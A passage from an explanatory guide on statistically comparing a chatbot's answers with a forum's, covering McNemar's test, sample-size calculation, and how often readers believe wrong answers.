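Free software can do these calculations. The Python library in *evalci* (2026) includes McNemar's test and uses an exact version when there are fewer than 25 split questions, because the formula above is less reliable with so few. If the chatbot answers each question several times, its score on each question is an average rather than right or wrong. The team can then use Miller's method, which calculates the difference between the two sources' scores on each question and the uncertainty of the average difference.

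For example, *DRBENCHER* (2026) applied McNemar's test to models' answers to 268 difficult research questions. Claude Opus 4.6 got 20.1% right and GPT-5.2 got 10.6%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Gemini Flash got 18.4%, and its difference from Claude could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

### How many questions to ask

The team should work out the number of questions before it starts, because a test that is too small may miss a real gap. Miller gives a formula for this. If d is the smallest gap worth detecting and s is the share of questions that will split the sources, a team that marks one answer from each source needs about

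n = 7.85 × (s − d²) / d²

questions to have an 80% chance of finding the gap. With s = 0.15, as in the example, a gap of 5 percentage points requires about 460 questions and a gap of 3 points about 1,300. If a test has only 82 questions, like the privacy study described earlier, and the sources split on the same share, it can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so the team needs more of them if several share a topic or come from the same person. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the real margin of error was three times what the formula gave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the margins reported in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

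The same paper describes a useful way to test the procedure beforehand, by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. There is no real difference between the sets, so a procedure that regularly shows one is faulty.

### Counting missed errors

The last step is to find out how many of the errors readers believe. In another invented case, both sources always answer. The chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and readers believe 60% of its errors because they sound plausible. The forum is wrong 15% of the time, but readers believe only 30% of its errors because comments and competing answers give them reasons to doubt.

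| Out of 1,000 questions | Chatbot | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 150 |
| Errors readers miss | 60 | 45 |
| Errors readers catch | 40 | 105 |

The chatbot leaves readers with a false belief 6% of the time (0.10 × 0.60) and the forum 4.5% of the time (0.15 × 0.30), so the chatbot misleads readers more often even though it is more accurate. For the chatbot to do as well as the forum, its readers would have to miss no more than 45% of its errors.

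To measure the share of errors that readers miss, the team needs a second group, made up of readers similar to the people who would normally ask the questions. The team randomly assigns each reader to one source and asks what they would conclude or do. Unlike the experts, the readers should see each answer as it normally appears, with its links, votes and comments, since these may help them catch a mistake. They should also be free to look further.

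The readers should see right and wrong answers in their natural proportions. If most of the answers were wrong, or if the instructions warned of errors, readers would be more suspicious than usual and would catch more errors than they normally do. Afterwards, the team should correct any false beliefs readers took from the answers, especially about health or safety. It should also count how often readers reject right answers, which the table leaves out.

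A reader who catches an error still has no answer. In the table, this happens to 105 forum readers and 40 chatbot readers, so the forum leads to 65 more repeat searches but 15 fewer false beliefs. The forum is therefore the better choice only if a false belief is more than about 4.3 times as bad as having to search again.
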